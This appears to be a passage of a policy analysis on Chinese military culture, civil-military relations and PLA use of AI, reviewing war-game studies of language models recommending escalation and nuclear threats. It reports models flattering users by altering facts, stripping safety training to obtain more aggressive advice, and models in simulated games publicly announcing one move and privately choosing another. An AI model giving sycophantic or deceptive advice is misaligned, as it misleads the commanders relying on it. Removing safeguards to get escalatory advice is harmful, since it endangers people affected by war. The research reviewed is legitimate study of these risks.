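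All these strategies fall under active defense, which allows attacks for defensive aims. Chinese strategists distinguish a first shot in politics from a first shot in battle. If Taiwan's government declared independence, Beijing could treat the declaration as the first shot, and the PLA could then fire missiles at airfields before anyone had fired on Chinese forces. Chinese officers could describe this as a counterattack, though Taiwan and the United States would see it as a surprise attack.

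AI could lower the threshold for such a strike. If a model's analysis of satellite images and shipping data indicated that American forces were preparing to intervene, officers could present an immediate attack on them as defense. Xi could still reject that advice, but active defense would give his officers an approved argument for striking first, and the software would give them evidence that he could not easily check.

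### What the theories imply for AI

In theory, officers who fear uncertainty would want AI that carries out a rehearsed plan faster than an enemy can respond. They would be tempted to remove human checks, since each one slows the plan. They would also favor missile-targeting software and cyberattack tools over the less glamorous job of protecting data centers and networks, much as the Second Artillery asked for more missiles before safer ones.

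Whether officers will favor delegating to machines is harder to predict. Software reduces uncertainty if it follows a plan exactly but adds to it if it behaves unexpectedly. Officers also resist innovations that threaten their careers. In May 1940, Britain's Air Staff tried to stop production of the fighters that soon won the Battle of Britain. PLA officers may welcome AI that guides their missiles but oppose AI that makes decisions for them.

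A frightened ruler might delegate anyway. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein feared an attack that would kill Iraq's leaders. He gave commanders in a trusted security force advance authority to fire 25 missiles with biological warheads, as well as 50 chemical warheads, at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. During the war, an American strike on an ammunition bunker caused an explosion so large that the Soviets and Israelis contacted Washington about it. Sagan warns that officers with such orders could mistake an explosion like that for a nuclear attack. AI would let a ruler give the same kind of standing order without trusting an officer, but an AI system could also mistake another explosion for a nuclear attack.

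| Prediction about the PLA's AI | Would confirm it | Would refute it | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed comes before human checks (Posen) | Units let software assign and fire weapons without approval of each strike | Rules keep the approval step even when targets escape | Not observed in units; officers have proposed it |
| Attack comes before defense (Van Evera) | Spending on AI for missile and cyber attack outgrows spending on protection | Protection gets as much money or more | Unclear; public requests cover both |
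| Officers resist AI that could replace them (Van Evera) | The army adopts AI for weapons but keeps it out of senior command | Generals give software operational command | Partly observed: *PLA Daily* defends the commander's authority while the army seeks targeting AI |
| Services build rival systems (Van Evera) | Services field separate systems for the same task that cannot share data | All services rely on one joint system | Partly observed: services record data differently, but CETC also sells a joint command system |
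| Officers urge war before a rival gains a decisive AI lead (Sagan) | Records show generals pressing for war and civilians refusing | Records show civilians pressing and generals refusing | Not observed; such advice would be secret |
| Units hide AI faults (Sagan) | A fault that operators concealed causes a second accident | Independent testers report faults and commanders fix them | Not observed for AI; army rules already warn against fabricated training results |
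| AI strengthens central control, if that is what PLA culture values (Kier) | Software sends more decisions to higher headquarters | Junior commanders get lasting authority to release autonomous weapons | Mixed; PLA writers recommend both |
| A major AI strategy needs party unity (Fravel) | A united leadership lets senior officers write one | One appears during an open split in the party | Not observed |

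The predictions that have been partly observed are weak tests, because many armies have services that keep their own data, and officers everywhere prefer tools that help them to tools that replace them. Evidence about who may release a weapon would be more useful, because Posen's reasoning suggests that militaries will remove approval steps, while a culture of central control would favor keeping them. The clearest evidence would come from exercises in which communications fail, because commanders would have to either let the software continue or make it stop.

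## Whether soldiers are more warlike than civilian leaders, in statistics and in China's wars

Posen and Van Evera argue that armies prefer to attack for organizational reasons, and the record of past conflicts supports this mainly in countries that soldiers govern. Soldiers and veterans in countries under firm civilian control seem slower than civilians to start a fight and readier to use heavy force once it begins. In China's wars, the party's top leader usually pressed for force while his generals disagreed among themselves.

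Most of the statistics count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These range from a show of force near a neighbor's coast to a full invasion, so a country can start many disputes without starting many wars.

### Soldiers under civilians and soldiers in charge

Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, compared American disputes from 1816 to 1992 with the share of veterans in the political elite. When there were more veterans, the United States started fewer disputes but used more force in the ones it did start. The result comes from one country with strong civilian control of the military. Veterans also fill the government in the decades after big wars, when the public may be tired of fighting, and that may partly explain why the country started fewer disputes.

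Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?*, compared many countries and found nearly the opposite. States under military government were significantly more likely to start militarized conflicts than states under civilian control. Both studies can be right, because the first is about former soldiers in an elected government and the second is about officers who run the state. Sechser's paper suggests a link between the two findings, which is that officers may have strong incentives to promote the use of force but hold back when civilians can punish them for a military failure.

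By that reasoning, PLA officers should behave more like American officers than like members of a junta, since few leaders have punished their generals as thoroughly as Xi. But American generals fear being blamed for a failed war, whereas Xi's punishments may make Chinese generals more afraid of seeming unready for one, which would give them a reason to promise success.

Territorial threats could also explain part of Sechser's result. Soldiers are more likely to take and keep power in countries that face such threats, and those countries have more disputes whoever governs them. The link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear once a comparison accounts for the threats. More than twenty years after Sechser's article, *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) still describes the findings across countries as mixed.

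### Leaders who served but never fought

Horowitz and Stam (2012) study individual leaders instead of governments in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*. They recorded the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Using one observation per leader per year up to 2001, they tested whether those backgrounds predicted which leaders started disputes. They count a leader as having seen combat if he deployed to a combat zone and risked death from enemy action.

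The researchers suggest that military service makes people comfortable with force, while combat teaches them the harm it does. In the raw figures, leaders who had served, with or without combat, started more disputes than leaders who had not. After the researchers accounted for national power, political institutions and recent threats, the difference disappeared for combat veterans but remained for leaders who had served without seeing combat.

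| Leader's background | Estimated chance of starting a dispute in a given year |
|---|---|
| No military service | 12% |
| Military service with combat | 13% |
| Former rebel | 17% |
| Military service without combat | 18% |
| Former rebel who also served without combat | 24% |

Military service without combat raises a leader's chance of starting a dispute by 55 percent, and a rebel past raises it by 58 percent, calculated from unrounded figures. Leaders who served without combat also have nearly twice the odds of starting a war, but that estimate is less certain because the data include few wars. These numbers come from a 2012 draft. The published article (Horowitz and Stam 2014) reports that the same two groups are the most likely to start disputes and wars.

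Horowitz and Stam argue that their finding does not arise because countries expecting trouble choose leaders with military backgrounds. They say countries usually choose leaders for economic and domestic reasons, and voters who expected a war would tend to prefer combat veterans, the less dangerous group. They also control for whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years.

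The effect of combat experience varies between states. In the most autocratic ones, excluding former rebels, the coefficients imply that combat veterans are about 8 percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than leaders who never served, and that leaders who served without seeing combat are about 15 points more likely. The explanation proposed for the veterans is that leaders in such states often reach power through violence, which favors men who learned from combat that force works.

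Xi's background is close to the riskier type, because he was a uniformed secretary to Geng Biao, a senior defense official, from 1979 to 1982 but has never fought. It is debatable whether this desk job should count as military service, and the data end before he took power. He also rose through party posts instead of a coup, so the explanation about violent careers hardly applies to him. Mao and Deng were former rebels with long experience of war, while Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao never served. On these estimates, China should have started more disputes under Mao and Deng than under Jiang and Hu, and it did fight more wars under them.

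A leader's background is still a small part of the explanation. In the same model, disputes rise steeply with a country's material power, and nearly all of that effect comes from the most powerful countries, which include China.

### Weeks's four kinds of dictatorship

Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argues that some dictators have to answer to other members of the regime for their foreign policy. How those people affect policy depends on whether they can remove the ruler and how they feel about using force. The ruler answers to civilian party leaders in a "machine" and to fellow officers in a "junta". A "boss" is a civilian ruler whom nobody can effectively restrain, and a "strongman" is a military one.

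Weeks expects civilian insiders to be more skeptical of force than officers, for whom it is a familiar tool. She expects bosses and strongmen to be dangerous because nobody can stop them and because the struggle for personal power favors men willing to use violence. She compared countries after 1945 and found that machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while the other three types started more disputes than machines. A contributor to an ISSF roundtable, part of a scholarly series on new security books, concluded that the United States therefore did not need to democratize the whole world to have a peaceful order.

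China could fit three of these four types. The percentages below are illustrative, not Weeks's estimates. They use the 12 percent average that Horowitz and Stam found for all leaders as the rate for a machine, and assume that the other types start disputes twice as often. A country as powerful as China would probably have higher rates in every row.

| China under | Type | Who could punish the leader for a bad war | Illustrative yearly chance of starting a dispute |
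|---|---|---|---|
| Collective leadership, as under Hu Jintao | Machine | Senior civilians in the party | 12% |
| Xi | Probably a boss | Hardly anyone | 24% |
| A committee of generals | Junta | Other generals | 24% |

An annual risk of 12 percent means a 47 percent chance of at least one dispute over five years, while an annual risk of 24 percent means a 75 percent chance. By this estimate, China took on most of the extra risk when it moved from collective leadership to one-man rule, and replacing Xi with generals might add little or no further risk.

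It is uncertain how to classify Xi. Weeks classes Mao as a personal ruler and his successors as leaders of a machine, but her data end before Xi took power. She measures personal rule by asking, among other things, whether high office depends on the leader's favor, whether he controls the security forces himself, and whether he has disrupted the military hierarchy. Xi's purges and control of appointments suggest that he is a boss. But he has not created a private army or groomed a relative to succeed him, and party bodies still meet to approve his decisions, even if they rarely refuse.

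The date of the change is also debatable. It could be 2018, when China abolished the presidential term limit, or 2022, when Xi filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. An analyst who sees a 70 percent chance that Xi is a boss and a 30 percent chance that he leads a machine would put the yearly risk at about 20 percent, a little below the junta's. If bosses start disputes only one and a half times as often as machines, the two types differ by six percentage points, and misclassifying Xi matters less.

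Two cases from China's own history do not fit the theory. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, when Weeks's data classify it as a machine. Under Xi, who is probably a boss, it has fought no war, although a clash on the Indian border in 2020 killed at least 24 soldiers. Two exceptions do not refute a pattern across dozens of countries, but they are a reason for caution about inferring Xi's intentions from his regime type.

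Giving the PLA control of frontier AI would not make China a junta, because Xi would still choose the generals and they still could not remove him for a bad decision. China would become more like a junta only if Xi or his successor came to depend so heavily on the officers running the systems that they could threaten his position. Otherwise, the statistics and the organizational theories both suggest that PLA control would do more to encourage forceful use of AI during a war than to make China start one.

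### Who wanted China's wars

In early October 1950, American-led forces were about to advance deep into North Korea, and Mao wanted to send troops to save it. Most of his senior colleagues hesitated. Lin Biao, one of his most successful commanders, argued against intervention and turned down the command, citing illness. Another general, Peng Dehuai, supported Mao at a meeting on October 5 and took the command. Mao wavered when Stalin would not promise immediate air cover, then went ahead. By China's official count, almost 200,000 of its soldiers died. The political scientist Andrew Kennedy, whose research Horowitz and Stam mention, thinks Mao's success as a rebel had convinced him that fighting would work again.

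In the months before the 1962 war with India, both sides set up posts on disputed land in the Himalayas. For much of that time, Chinese troops had orders not to fire first. Early that year Wang Jiaxiang, the civilian who managed the party's relations with foreign parties, argued for easing tension with several countries, including India, and Mao condemned him for it. In October Mao decided on a large attack. His generals planned it and seem to have supported it, but there is no good evidence that they had to persuade him. A month after the attack began, China declared a ceasefire and gave up most of the land it had taken in the east.

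On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. According to Chinese accounts, local commanders drew up the plan and Beijing approved it. That makes Zhenbao the clearest of these cases of soldiers proposing the violence, though they did so after years of Soviet pressure and in a political climate that Mao had created. Mao then asked four veteran marshals to assess the danger. They reported in July that a large Soviet attack was unlikely, and one of them, Chen Yi, later suggested high-level talks with the United States.

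In October 1969, Chinese leaders feared a Soviet surprise attack, and Lin Biao put the armed forces on high alert. Historians disagree about whether Mao had approved the order in advance. If he had not, an officer acting on his own took a precaution that Moscow could have mistaken for preparation for war.

Deng Xiaoping was the main advocate of the invasion of Vietnam in February 1979. He wanted to punish Vietnam for invading Cambodia and signing a treaty with the Soviet Union, and he overrode the doubts of several senior commanders. The invasion lasted about a month. Deng was then both a vice premier and the chief of the General Staff, so whether this counts as a civilian's war depends partly on how he is classified.

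The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 gives more support to the idea that soldiers are more warlike than civilian leaders. In January 1995, Jiang Zemin made a fairly conciliatory speech about Taiwan. After Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit the United States in June, senior officers wanted a tougher response, and critics blamed Jiang and the foreign ministry for being too soft. The PLA fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that summer, and again in March 1996 before the island's first direct presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. According to most accounts, the generals asked for intimidation, not invasion, and by the end Jiang had adopted much of their position.

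China's top leader pressed for force in Korea, India and Vietnam, and approved the 1969 ambush. Generals opposed him or had doubts in Korea and Vietnam, much as some did over martial law in 1989. Only in 1995 do the generals appear clearly more hawkish than the civilians, and the leader at that time had no military record and had not yet secured his position. A strong Chinese leader has been able to fight over his generals' objections, but a weak one may find it harder to resist them when they want to act.

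The sample is biased, however, because it contains only crises in which China used force. If generals demanded an attack and the leader refused, outsiders would probably never hear about it. For example, China did not use force after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the high command's advice remains secret. The history therefore shows that Chinese generals are sometimes cautious, but not how often.

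### Two readings of Chinese strategic culture

If neither generals nor civilians are consistently more warlike, they may share assumptions about when force is right. Two scholars have described those assumptions in nearly opposite terms.

In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied China's classic military texts and the Ming dynasty's policy toward the Mongols. He found two sets of ideas. One was the Confucian preference for virtue and diplomacy, which he considered mostly symbolic. The other treated conflict as normal and enemies as unlikely to compromise, and recommended attacking when the state was strong enough. Ming officials followed the second, proposing offensives when they had the resources and turning to walls, trade or payments when they were weak. Johnston later found similar thinking in Mao's strategy.

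Andrew Scobell, in *China's Use of Military Force* (2003), thinks the peaceful ideas make force easier to justify. He describes a "cult of defense" in which Chinese leaders sincerely believe that their country is peaceful and fights only when forced to, so they can regard almost any use of force as defensive, including a first strike. Scobell also compared soldiers with statesmen in several of these crises. He did not find the soldiers consistently more eager to fight, though he describes them as taking a harder line than many civilians over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

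Johnston's and Scobell's accounts imply different predictions about a China with a large lead in AI. Johnston's account holds that Chinese restraint depends heavily on weakness, so a decisive lead would remove much of that restraint, whoever ran the laboratories. Scobell's account implies that leaders would still need to see themselves as responding to someone else's aggression. That would be easy over Taiwan but harder if China were imposing terms on distant countries that had not threatened it.

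Neither account fits the wars perfectly. China fought the United States in 1950 and attacked the far stronger Soviet Union in 1969, which is hard to explain if, as Johnston argues, it attacks mainly when it is strong. Johnston's defenders can answer that the Zhenbao ambush was a small operation in which China had local superiority. Scobell's account fits the official justifications for all five cases, but this is weak evidence because almost every government says it is defending itself. Both books describe ideas that civilian and military leaders share, so neither gives much reason to think that moving AI from civilian to military control would change the basic judgment about when to fight.

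### If machines do the dying

The data on leaders end in 2001 and the data on American veterans end in 1992, well before armies could use AI to replace many people in combat. If soldiers are cautious because their own people die, replacing those people with machines could make them less cautious.

Horowitz and Stam list several reasons older scholars gave for why soldiers might be more cautious about war than civilians. They are the ones who will be killed, and a defeat can end a senior officer's career, or worse. Officers also tend to think that civilians underestimate the losses and risks of war. Drones and autonomous boats reduce the risk of death but mostly leave the other reasons in place. A PLA commander who lost 500 drones in a failed blockade would have fewer bereaved families to face than one who lost a warship, but he would still have to explain the failure to Xi.

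The Chinese cases offer weak evidence that generals are less willing to use force when they expect many deaths. Leading generals hesitated over Korea, where they expected heavy casualties. They were most assertive in 1995, when they proposed firing missiles into empty water. But Mao was a much more dominant leader than Jiang, and in 1950 China had just come out of a civil war, so the two crises differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expected casualties.

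Machines would reduce the risk to Chinese soldiers far more in some operations than in others. An invasion of Taiwan would still put tens of thousands of soldiers on ships and beaches. A drone blockade, an attack on satellites or a campaign of sabotage by AI agents would put hardly any Chinese lives at risk at the start. Officers' caution would therefore weaken most for limited attacks, which they could present as low-risk and reversible, although the United States might respond with a much larger war. Some of this change might not show up in the statistics, since the usual data on militarized disputes leave out most cyberattacks.

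The effect also depends on how much leaders care about casualties. *Choosing Your Battles*, by Feaver and Gelpi, the same two scholars who studied American veterans, tries to refute the idea of "casualty phobia" in the United States since the Vietnam War, according to the Independent Institute's review. If leaders already accept deaths in wars they consider important, saving lives will change few of their decisions. Xi faces no elections, but many Chinese soldiers are only children, and heavy losses might threaten his standing in ways that are hard to measure in advance.

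AI could also change what soldiers learn from military service. A drone operator hundreds of miles from the front does not risk death, so Horowitz and Stam would code him as having served without seeing combat. Many PLA officers already have no combat experience. A soldier who was 20 during China's invasion of Vietnam is now about 67, and the purges have removed Zhang Youxia, who fought in that war. Wuthnow already doubts that the new generals could restrain Xi.

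The study is weak evidence that PLA generals will also be more warlike, because it covers heads of state, who decide on war, while the generals only advise. In the most autocratic countries, leaders who had seen combat were also more likely to start disputes than those who had never served, so an army without combat veterans is not necessarily less cautious.

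## Experiments with AI advice in war games and command tests

Most published experiments put a language model in charge of a country, or ask it what a country should do, and record its choices. They do not measure how a commander changes his mind after reading a model's advice, which matters more for an army that insists on human command. The models often chose force, though the rate varied with the model, the wording of the question and the time limit. In a large 2026 test, the models most and least likely to recommend nuclear threats were both Chinese. The PLA's own tests reportedly measured speed and memory rather than aggression.

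### Eight countries run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five American models in three scenarios: no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

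The researchers scored each action by severity on a scale from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with nonviolent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. When there was no initial conflict, the average daily score of countries run by GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02. The increase is equivalent to slightly more than one extra act of nonviolent escalation per country per day.

All five models escalated early, and none later de-escalated by a statistically significant amount. But most of the increases in escalation between the start and end of the simulations were not statistically significant either. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 percent of their actions. Rivera and colleagues gave some countries conflicting aims, which may explain part of the escalation.

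A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm was far more dangerous, and about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear. Rivera and colleagues warn that users can easily undo such training. PLA units can download and retrain Chinese models that have published weights, and a retrained copy might give more aggressive advice than the public version that researchers test.

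People seem to be more cautious than models in similar games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that in 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with American national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. That suggests a model's advice could lead an experienced officer to favor force, but only if he trusted it over his own judgment.

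### How Chinese models answer

CSIS and the company Scale AI have tested Chinese models twice. The earlier test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), put 400 scenarios to seven models, swapping in different countries to produce 66,473 questions. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B was one of three models that recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

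The later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers nuclear policy and includes four Chinese models. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every question five times, shuffled the options each time and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

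| Model | Developer | Nuclear threat or use, all states | Nuclear threat or use, advising China | Questions with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu (China) | 22.9% | 19.6% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 20.3% | 18.8% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 15.5% | 13.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 15.1% | 11.8% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | 13.2% | 8.7% | 72% |
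| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 9.9% | 9.2% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 9.7% | 10.7% | 36% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu (China) | 8.3% | 6.4% | 49% |

Nearly all of these nuclear answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. The four Chinese models chose a nuclear option in 17 percent of answers on average, compared with 12 percent for the American ones, but one of the Chinese models, ERNIE, had the lowest rate of all. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to the developers' nationality. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), which includes five Chinese models, notes that a test with one model per developer cannot separate the effect of nationality from the effects of a model's size or training.

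The two models with the highest rates come from DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose models the PLA has sought for its own systems. Their answers were also the least consistent. The researchers asked DeepSeek each escalation question five times, and it gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42 percent of the questions. An officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again.

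The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 12 percent for China and 10 percent for the United States. The rate was slightly higher for China than for the United States, although in the 2025 test the models had often recommended less force for China. The findings may be compatible, because the 2025 test counted attacks and blockades, which a country with strong conventional forces can carry out without threatening to use nuclear weapons.

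In a small sample that the researchers read by hand, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. This suggests that stated doctrine can restrain a model's advice. But whoever writes a military system's instructions could tell it to ignore that doctrine.

### The same model in a different game

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, both sides moved at the same time. Each announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

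In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2 had recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers on escalation. Part of the gap comes from different counting methods, since Payne's games averaged about 16 turns and a single nuclear use on any turn was enough for a game to count. But a model in a game also faces an opponent who fights back, and it may be losing. A model that looks restrained when answering single questions may still be dangerous in a long crisis.

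Deadlines had an especially large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. Still, an attack on Taiwan would also have deadlines, such as the expected arrival of American reinforcements. If the PLA tested a decision-support system only in unhurried exercises, it could miss how the advice changed when time was short.

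None of the models Payne tested chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Such a model would give poor advice to a commander who needed to end a war.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. In the 2026 benchmark, the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points and GLM's by 4.1, but did not significantly change ERNIE's or Qwen's. All the questions were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, so the answers might differ in Chinese.

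Long war games make it hard to tell which detail caused a decision. *The Prompt War* (2025) therefore uses a simpler design, giving models nearly identical descriptions of a possible military intervention and varying seven facts, including the chance of victory and the expected casualties. This makes it clearer which facts affect the decision, but it leaves out the opponent's response.

The models in these tests also face no consequences if an attack fails. A commander who reads their advice could die, lose his soldiers or face Xi's discipline inspectors, so he might reject a recommendation that a model would have carried out by itself.

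The results also go out of date quickly. In 2025 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the most escalatory models, but a year later Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that most often recommended no escalation. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* covers newer versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM than the nuclear benchmark, and predicts that its results will change as developers retrain their models. The PLA, however, may keep using an old model on a closed network long after its developer has replaced it.

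### Whether people follow the advice

A model that recommends aggressive action matters only if officers follow its advice. They may rely on a machine too much, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both in *What is Human in Judgment?*, using 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

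The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the civilians'. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain this but cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and those who did had not yet commanded troops. China was one of the nine countries, but its participants were urban civilians, so the experiment provides little evidence about how PLA officers would respond.

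Following a machine's advice can also make an officer less violent. In 1988, the combat system of the American cruiser Vincennes correctly identified an approaching Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this and shot the plane down.

Better software could make excessive trust more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. PLA officers may also defer to software because, after the purges, an officer who ignored a system's recommendation and then failed would leave a record that investigators could use against him.

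AI models may also produce the answers a commander wants. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* described AI models altering facts to match their users' biases as a "severe threat". If the newspaper is right, AI would amplify a commander's existing aggression or caution. That is plausible, but a newspaper's warning is much weaker evidence than an experiment with officers would be.

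### The commander in the laboratory

The "AI commander" at the Joint Operations College replaced a human player in war games rather than advising one. The South China Morning Post traced it to a paper published in May 2024 by the senior engineer Jia Chenxing and his team. The program had supreme command in simulations involving every branch of the PLA.

Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* explains that a Chinese lab built the program because the PLA wanted to test its plans for Taiwan and the South China Sea in many simulations but had too few senior commanders with time to take part. The program made the decisions those commanders would have made. Its aggressiveness would therefore depend partly on which commanders its designers imitated, and its choices are poor evidence of what advice an AI system would give a real headquarters.

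### What was 43 percent faster

The claim that a Chinese AI system beat human commanders comes from Bo Huang's paper on the planning tool for battalion headquarters. The paper appeared in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). Huang's team compared the tool with five military experts in a simulated beach landing. The experts had served for an average of 12 years and had experience researching amphibious warfare.

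CW Pakistan reports that the tool let the command team act 43 percent faster "than before", which compares a team using the tool with a team working without it. Other outlets changed this into a comparison between the system and human commanders. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the system decided 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* gives both versions. Both outlets credit the South China Morning Post.

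The 43 percent figure is ambiguous even in its original form. If the tool reduced the time needed by 43 percent, a ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes. If it increased the number of decisions per hour by 43 percent, the same decision would take seven minutes. The 90 percent accuracy figure refers to the tool's recall of important data under electronic jamming, not how often it made the right decision.

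Second-hand accounts of this journal may be unreliable. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the South China Morning Post badly misread an earlier paper in the journal, which the newspaper presented as linking a military AI to Baidu's model. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent after that report.

None of these accounts of Huang's test includes a measure of aggression, but the one piece of advice they describe was cautious. As Chinese armor moved inland, the tool detected that it had no information about the enemy's reserves, which could have been preparing an ambush. Digi24 says the tool recommended sending reconnaissance units, while La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says it assigned them itself. If it did assign them, it was already exercising some command.

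Faster decisions could still make a crisis more dangerous. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow down and consider the other side's position. That concern applies more to a decision to start a war than to decisions made by a battalion already under fire.

The tool also has a "cold start" problem because it has no baseline for a commander whose past decisions are not on record. The purges have given the PLA many new commanders. If the tool learns from their earlier choices, it may reinforce their habits as well as speed up their work. Its developers trained it for coastal operations, and it is untested in cities and mountains, according to Сизов. An invasion force in Taiwan would encounter both soon after leaving the beach.
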